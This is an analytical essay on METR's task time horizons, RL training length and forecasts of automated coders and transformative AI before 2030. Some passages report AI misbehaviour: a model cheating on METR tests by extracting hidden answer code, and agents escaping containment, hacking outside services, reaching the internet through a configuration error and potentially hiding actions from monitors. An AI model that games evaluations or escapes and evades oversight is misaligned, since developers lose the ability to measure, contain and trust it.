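METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR first works out how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Successful attempts of one, two and four hours would give two hours. The professionals average about five years of experience but don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

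An AI agent then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and tokens. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the success rates, which one can write as

success at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with an *h* of two hours and a β of 1 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and about a tenth when β is 0.6.

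METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row are still one-hour tasks. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, so an agent gets plenty of feedback along the way. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the group of people METR timed as small and biased. He cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that very few of the tasks punish mistakes.

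A long METR task may contain no early mistake like the clinic's bad database layout, which causes trouble only three days later. Success on these tasks is good evidence that an agent can keep working through hours of problems with frequent feedback, but weaker evidence that it can judge early decisions whose effects appear much later.

### From one hour to sixteen

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from those estimates. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the row for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

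| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
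| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The January figures in the table don't include this correction, but it makes little difference to the trend because 20% is only about a third of a doubling.

In the January data, task length doubles every 89 days for models released since 2024, which is about 17-fold growth a year. The doubling time is 131 days when measured from 2023 and 196 days when measured from 2019. It also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper although the models were the same.

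The latest figures are very uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, or nearly four doublings, which is about 11 months of progress at 89 days per doubling. Lee explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. He quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also doubtful, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

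### Measurements after the tasks ran out

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

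In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in five other ways, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) is a broader update from November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

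Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this to training, since RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

Ill-defined success and slow confirmation are different problems, and only slow confirmation concerns the training horizon. An expert can read and score a philosophical argument within minutes, so a developer could give a model quick feedback on this task even without an automatic check. The results on judgement therefore suggest that verifiable rewards have limits, but they are poor evidence that models need longer episodes.

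### Have the doublings slowed?

Growth in task length shows no sign of slowing up to about 12 hours. The 50% horizon doubled about 2.4 times in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. It then more than doubled in under three months with Claude Opus 4.6, although the confidence intervals for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overlap so much that the true gain could have been far smaller. This counts against the simplest version of the bottleneck view, in which each doubling takes noticeably longer than the one before.

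The growth in released systems' task lengths isn't evidence against the view that each doubling takes more RL than the last. METR's chart plots horizons against release dates, not against compute. While RL was a small part of the training bill, developers could increase it cheaply, so the horizon could keep doubling on schedule even if the RL needed for each doubling rose. Growth would slow only when developers could no longer increase RL so quickly.

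Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons tests the other view, because both would grow in the same proportion if a model simply made fewer fatal mistakes per hour of work. The 80% figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. All three models were tested on METR's old set of tasks.

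| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

The 50% horizon tripled from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. The models got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, which the compounding view doesn't predict. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* then reports a METR 80% horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the 80% horizon grew more than sixfold in a few months after growing little for most of a year. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar over the whole series. A few faulty or unusually hard short tasks can hold down the 80% horizon for several models in a row, so three models are too few to reject the compounding view.

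### OpenAI's own research tasks

METR's tasks are tests, but developers have recently published figures for real work. A chart from OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* groups the company's research tasks by how long a person would need, and gives the share that AI agents completed with and without help. Agents completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without human intervention. Naam, a technology writer who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, used the chart to estimate an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026. The horizon for July alone was about the same, so he sees almost no progress. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is about 12 times longer.

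Other accounts of the same work report improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, although more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports larger gains between March and October, with success rates rising from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

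Both readings can be right, because they describe different parts of the curve. The lower two rows of this table show the results of drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
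| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. This is only a rough guide, because the curve was fitted to only two points, so it matches them exactly, and the 80% values are far below the length of the shortest tasks used. Still, the 80% values are close to those in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam estimates 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google.

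He concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends imply. He and METR both give fair warning against treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary research. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. But an 80% horizon of a few minutes mostly reflects why agents fail at short tasks. If one short request in six is unclear or depends on something only the researcher knows, the 80% horizon stays short however well the agent handles long projects.

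Some of the gain on long tasks may also come from the choice of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of launches and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers delegated more monitoring and less programming, the overall success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

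OpenAI's figures therefore don't clearly support either view. If agents had only halved their rate of fatal mistakes, both horizons would have doubled. The larger gain on long tasks could mean that the agents learned to recover from mistakes or manage longer work, which long-horizon RL would teach. It could equally mean that researchers learned which long jobs to give them.

### Why the trend cannot identify its cause

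Even perfect measurements of the horizon wouldn't show which kind of training lengthened it, because developers change the pre-trained model, the RL, the amount of reasoning and the software around the model at the same time between one model and the next.

The step from o1 to o3 is one of the few where outsiders know roughly how much one of these inputs changed. RL compute increased tenfold, and the time horizon tripled, from about 40 minutes to about two hours. If RL caused the whole increase, the extra compute produced about 1.6 doublings of the horizon. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from the effects of the other changes, and the extra RL could have consisted of more short problems or of longer ones.

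*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in task length mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. Models could have learned these behaviors from either long training episodes or short debugging exercises.

METR's comparison of two testing programs gives some idea of how much the software around a model affects its results. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in one program and 164 in the other, while o3's horizon was 94 minutes in the first and 78 in the second. These differences are small compared with the growth in horizons since 2024, and some are noise. Both programs are general-purpose and METR used them at about the same time, so the comparison doesn't measure how much developers have gained from better ways of summarising earlier work or dividing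 a job among agents.

AI systems now also help to develop their successors. In an 11-week investigation described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using AI in its research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find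 that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

If METR is right, AI assistance with research could hide a bottleneck. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes twice as much research as the last, because longer tasks are harder to build and score. If AI assistance also doubles the pace of research each time, the horizon will still double at regular intervals. A steady trend therefore doesn't show that longer horizons are as easy to reach as shorter ones.

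### Trained on long tasks, or able to run for a long time

The most direct evidence would be the length of the tasks that developers use in training, and DeepSeek's account of R1 is unusually specific about this. Even the 9,000-token answers that R1-Zero wrote by the end of its training take only a minute and a half at 100 tokens a second, so its training was short-horizon RL throughout.

Models have also been trained on much longer tasks. *KLong* is the clearest published example of training on tasks that involve hours of work, although it does not use end-to-end RL on the longest ones.

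Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Containers are isolated environments in which a model can run programs. Their use suggests that at least some of the training involved acting with tools instead of only writing answers. It doesn't show how long the training episodes were, because an episode in a container can last anywhere from 30 seconds to 30 hours.

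Developers' claims about long runs are a different kind of evidence. Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application. That figure is how long the finished model ran, not how long its training tasks were. If the software around it summarised the work and started afresh every half hour, the run consisted of more than 60 stretches, each no longer than an exercise that short-horizon RL could include. A developer could also have trained the model on day-long projects, and the finished application would look much the same.

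Task time horizons can also mislead in the opposite direction, making long-horizon RL look slower than it is, because they measure how long tasks take humans. If a model works at four times human speed, it finishes a 12-hour task in three hours, which allows 720 successive rounds of training in 90 days. Developers could therefore have trained on tasks as long as the longest in METR's range without waiting impossibly long for feedback.

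## What forecasters expect before 2030, and why

Forecasters who have seen the same task lengths and training curves give dates that differ by almost twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different things. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast an automated coder. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Ord forecasts AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, forecasts the automation of all work that people can do remotely. *Broad Timelines*, Ord's 2026 Forethought essay, collects several of these dates.

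| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Ord | Transformative AI, as he defines it | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

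The first and last rows of the table don't contradict each other, because an automated coder could exist for years before AI transforms the economy. The forecasts also have wide ranges around their medians. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at the level of top experts is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. His April update moved his median for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, so the 2030 in the table may be out of date. Ord's 80% interval runs from three years to 100, which implies about a 10% chance by 2029. He puts the chance within five years at about one in five.

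Larger groups disagree just as much. In 2023, researchers asked thousands of AI scientists when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined 80% interval ran from years to centuries, and the combined estimate of the time remaining had shrunk by about 30% in a year.

### Extrapolating from coding tasks

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved up their median dates for an automated coder, which had been late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. Their main evidence is METR's series of task time horizons. After seeing newer models, they shortened their assumed doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

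A simple extrapolation shows how much these changes matter. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours in spring 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double about 9.4 times to reach it. That takes 37 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 52 months if it doubles every 5.5, so the faster rate saves over a year. The lower requirement saves another six months. Even with both changes, the horizon would only reach a working year in about mid-2029, so Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 implies he expects growth to speed up.

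If the doubling time returned to 5.5 months, the same extrapolation would give a later date, the summer of 2030. But METR's tasks no longer measure the strongest models reliably, so a slowdown would be harder to notice than it was a year ago. A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, which it attributes to better modelling and evidence.

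As supporting evidence, Kokotajlo also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. He adds that events had moved about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published in 2025, and that at this pace an automated coder would arrive in 2028. He gives a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expect automated AI research even sooner than he does.

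This forecast could hold if short-horizon RL keeps increasing the length of tasks models can complete, or if developers can afford enough long-horizon RL. It would fail if models needed long episodes to get beyond a certain task length and those episodes cost too much. Extrapolating from past progress can't show in advance whether such a threshold exists.

### Skills learned one environment at a time

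Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that developers' heavy spending on RL is a reason to doubt short timelines. Developers buy RL environments from a chain of suppliers so that models can practise tasks such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and expects it in the next decade or two.

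Patel illustrates the problem with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are useful, which is that they can learn such a task from a few corrections. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and he doesn't think it's worth building a separate training process for every small part of every job.

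Patel's argument counts against long-horizon RL as well as short-horizon RL on narrow tasks. He thinks models mainly lack a way to learn while they work, and longer training episodes wouldn't necessarily provide one. A model could practise building booking systems for a thousand simulated clinics, in forty-hour episodes, and still not know what the receptionists at the next clinic mean by a "free" slot.

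Patel also infers from developers' behaviour that they privately expect models to remain poor at learning on the job. He says a company about to automate AI research wouldn't need to teach its models to make consultants' slides. This argument is less convincing, because a company that expected to automate research in three years would still want revenue from consultants until then. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once on common tools such as browsers.

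A reader of Ord's essay on RL suggested two ways narrow training could still be enough. One is for RL to teach a model to prepare data and build RL environments, so that the model could then train itself for each new job. This would answer the macrophage example, since a custom training process is too expensive only when people have to build it.

The other approach is for a model to keep its experience in its context, the text it can read while working. At 40,000 tokens a day, three years of experience would fill about 44 million tokens. A context of 1 million tokens, which some models already supported in 2025, holds 25 days. The reader noted that models don't use such long contexts well after pre-training alone, and that RL might teach them to. If so, learning on the job would require training on very long inputs, and perhaps on long episodes, which would make Cotra's argument about learning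 to learn relevant again.

Patel expects gradual progress. In December 2025 he predicted that developers would release something they called continual learning within a year, but that matching how people learn on the job might take another five to ten years. He compares continual learning with learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers are still improving. By 2030 he expects models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work. A model that could learn a job's peculiarities from ordinary feedback, and then apply what it learned elsewhere, would remove his main reason for longer timelines.

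### Could automated researchers remove the bottleneck?

People who expect transformative AI within five years reply to Patel that models only need enough specialised skill to automate AI research, and that millions of automated researchers can then work out how to make models learn as people do. Cotra's 2022 update relied on a similar argument. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for decades.

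A system can be very good at research in one field without learning as efficiently as a person. AlphaProof learns far less efficiently than a child, yet it proves theorems that almost no one can. Whether this extends to AI research depends on how much of that work has clear goals and quick checks, as proving theorems does.

Erdil has two objections. He thinks a researcher's job involves a lot of messy detail that coding tests leave out, so automating it may be about as hard as automating remote work in general. He also thinks AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. If automated researchers multiplied the supply of ideas but not the supply of chips, a shortage of computing power for experiments would soon limit their progress.

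Erdil calls his own arguments here not very strong. If they fail, he considers rapid self-improvement through software alone about as likely as not. He gives a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for several months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is far less than a tenfold speedup, and Anthropic's computing power was also growing.

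Automated research could reduce some difficulties of long-horizon RL more than others. Human or automated researchers might find better ways to estimate the value of half-finished work, which would reduce noise and let a model learn more from each episode. They might also build simulations that run faster than real projects. But they couldn't make a customer reply sooner, and they would have to test each new training method by running it. If testing a method for ten-hour episodes takes three weeks, a million researchers could run many tests at once but would still wait three weeks for the results that determine the next round.

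### How much more RL developers can afford

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and projects that this will continue to 2030. At 4.6-fold a year, total training compute would grow about 100-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029. RL compute could grow faster if developers gave it a larger share of the total. Since developers don't publish the current share, the table shows two possibilities.

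| RL's share of training compute at the end of 2026 | Share at the end of 2029 | Growth in RL compute | Number of tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100× | 2.0 |
| 50% | 90% | 180× | 2.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 500× | 2.7 |
| 10% | 90% | 900× | 3.0 |

If the trend holds, developers can therefore increase RL compute tenfold two or three more times before 2030. Ord believes growth in frontier pre-training compute has already fallen below threefold a year. If total training compute grew threefold a year, there would be room for 1.4 to 2.4 tenfold increases in RL compute.

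Chips may be the tightest limit. Epoch AI projects that the capacity of the leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the largest training runs. It regards this as manageable because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of that capacity in 2025. But if training grows fourfold a year, a single run would need about 40% of the world's capacity by 2030, and three companies training at the same time would need more than all of it. At fivefold a year, one run alone would need more than the world's capacity. Developers could train for longer on fewer chips, but they also need chips to serve their customers.

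The power demand of frontier AI would grow about 2.1-fold a year, or roughly ninefold in three years. The largest models would need gigawatts of power, close to the average demand of a large city, and Epoch AI expects developers to spread the work across several data centres. A cluster large enough to train the leading models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI thinks revenue could justify that cost, because leading developers' revenue had been tripling each year.

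The reader who raised long contexts was less optimistic about funding. They estimated that the cost of frontier training had grown about sixfold every two years, and that the industry could finance at most two or three more years of such growth from late 2025. After that, training compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper. If so, most of the remaining increase in RL compute would come by 2028.

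### What the extra RL would buy

By Ord's rule, the two or three tenfold increases in RL compute that developers could afford would help about as much as letting a model reason 10 to 30 times longer. He estimates that matching the step from one GPT model to the next would take a million times as much RL compute, or six tenfold increases, so developers could achieve between a third and a half of such a step. Hilton's more favourable guess of 1,000 to 10,000 times would give them between half a step and a whole one.

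Ord concludes that most further gains from RL will require models to use more reasoning tokens, and he doubts that customers will pay for this indefinitely. Many people pay $20 a month, a little under a dollar a day, and he thinks companies could charge typical consumers at most about $10 a day in the near future. That leaves room for one tenfold increase in reasoning per question. After that, reasoning could expand only as fast as its cost falls, which he estimates is about threefold a year. He allows that some businesses might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much per question, perhaps for programming, but he is sceptical.

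One of Ord's readers expected the next three tenfold increases in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the previous three, because more RL would let models make good use of even more reasoning. The models could then do longer jobs, which are worth more to customers. Ord did not think most customers' willingness to pay would rise nearly as fast as the amount of reasoning. Both expect RL to let models do longer tasks, so they disagree mainly about the market for those tasks.

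METR's time horizons allow a rough check on what short timelines require. Between o1 and o3, RL compute grew tenfold and the 50% time horizon tripled. Suppose RL caused the whole rise in the horizon, and every further tenfold increase in RL compute triples the 80% horizon too. A developer would then need nearly six tenfold increases to get from three hours to Kokotajlo's year of work, about twice as many as the budget allows. If better algorithms also made RL three times as efficient each year, the developer would gain the equivalent of another 1.4 tenfold increases by the end of 2029, for a total of 3.4 to 4.4, which is still too few.

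This calculation depends on a single pair of models, so it can't rule out an automated coder before 2030, but it suggests that more RL compute alone won't produce one on Kokotajlo's schedule. The rest of the improvement would have to come from better pre-trained models, faster progress in algorithms or better software around the model. Horizons grew at least eightfold in about a year from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, and that growth probably already depended on some of these.

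Better execution could also bring improvement. Developers get only one or a few attempts at each new scale of training, often on new machines, and some go badly. If developers became more competent, the same compute might produce a larger jump. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* argues that this is unlikely to cause a sudden acceleration, because by the time developers have learned to train well at one scale, they are already moving to the next and making new mistakes.

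### From capable models to an automated economy

Erdil's date is later than the others mainly because he bases it on economic data. He estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. If AI did all of that work, he reasons, the AI industry's revenue would be about as large. He uses chip maker Nvidia's revenue as the best available trend and extends its exponential growth from 2025. It reaches $20 trillion in seven or eight years, which already puts full automation after 2030. He expects growth to slow as revenue rises, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so his median is about 20 years. He gives full automation within ten years a 30% chance.

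Erdil's estimate depends heavily on that slowdown. AI companies' revenue growth had not clearly slowed by early 2026, when Kokotajlo noted that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing tenfold a year into the $10 billion range. If growth continued at the earlier rate, Erdil's date would move up to the early 2030s, and only faster growth would move it before 2030.

He also expects the work itself to need enormous amounts of computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks with many steps. He attributes this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks evolution has made easy for people are hard for computers. As AI takes on more human work, he expects its advantage in speed and cost to shrink.

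So his threshold is the point at which the world's AI systems perform more computation than all human brains combined. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, 8 billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24. Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, equal to 4 million brains. If chip capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, it would equal about 260 million brains at the end of 2029 and pass the threshold in 2034, well before 2045 but after 2030. The threshold may be too high, since only some people have jobs they could do remotely.

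Erdil's point about speed also matters for training. If an agent works less than ten times as fast as a person, a project that takes a person 30 days of continuous work takes the agent more than three days, so a 90-day training run has room for fewer than 30 rounds. If agents slow down further on harder jobs, the waits in long-horizon RL will grow longer as developers reach the tasks for which they might need that method most.

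### When developers stop training

The main causes of delay that Epoch AI considered were regulation, nervous investors, and shortages of chips or power. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training because it couldn't contain its own models. During a test in July, its models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the pause covered RL on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

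A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed RL on its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had tightened security and blocked internet access. In tests of the new defences, OpenAI's agents still found ways to escape and reach the internet. The company then closed those routes.

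The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If horizons double every four months, that is about a fifth of a doubling, so the pauses on their own hardly affect a forecast for 2030. But OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from raising its security standards, and part of that cost will continue after training resumes.

These measures probably hinder long-horizon RL more than short-horizon RL. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models with code execution in its research clusters. A model can practise competition mathematics without running code, but it needs to run code to practise building a booking system. Many long jobs also involve websites, other companies' software and messages to people, so a developer that blocks the internet has to simulate them. And an agent that works for ten hours has more opportunities to find a weakness than one that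 works for a minute.

The pauses affected short coding exercises as well as long tasks, because both need a place to run programs. But a developer can isolate and monitor a ten-minute exercise fairly easily. In October METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Another serious escape could lead to a much longer pause. Kokotajlo and Lifland made their April forecasts before any of these incidents.

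### Whether a new method arrives in time

Forecasters with long timelines generally accept that an unexpected advance could shorten them. Ord expects compute to contribute less to progress unless a new way of scaling appears or a breakthrough makes RL more efficient. Epoch AI, which is confident that compute will keep growing, says its method can't predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because nobody knows whether that requires new algorithms. Silver, LeCun and Byrnes think new algorithms are needed, but they propose different ones.

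A new method would have to spread quickly to matter before 2030, and recent experience shows this is possible. Ten months passed between the launch of OpenAI's first reasoning model and the gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. But RL on language models built on years of earlier work and used machines that developers already had. Many researchers had also predicted models would need to make better use of inference compute. An approach that learned without pre-training, as Silver proposes, would have less to build on.

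Erdil observes that the most important software innovations in AI seem to take a lot of compute to discover, and that many of them work only at large scale. If that is also true of the next one, the large developers are most likely to find it, and they would have to use chips that could otherwise go to RL. If Byrnes is right that the method will need little compute, a small group could find it without much warning.
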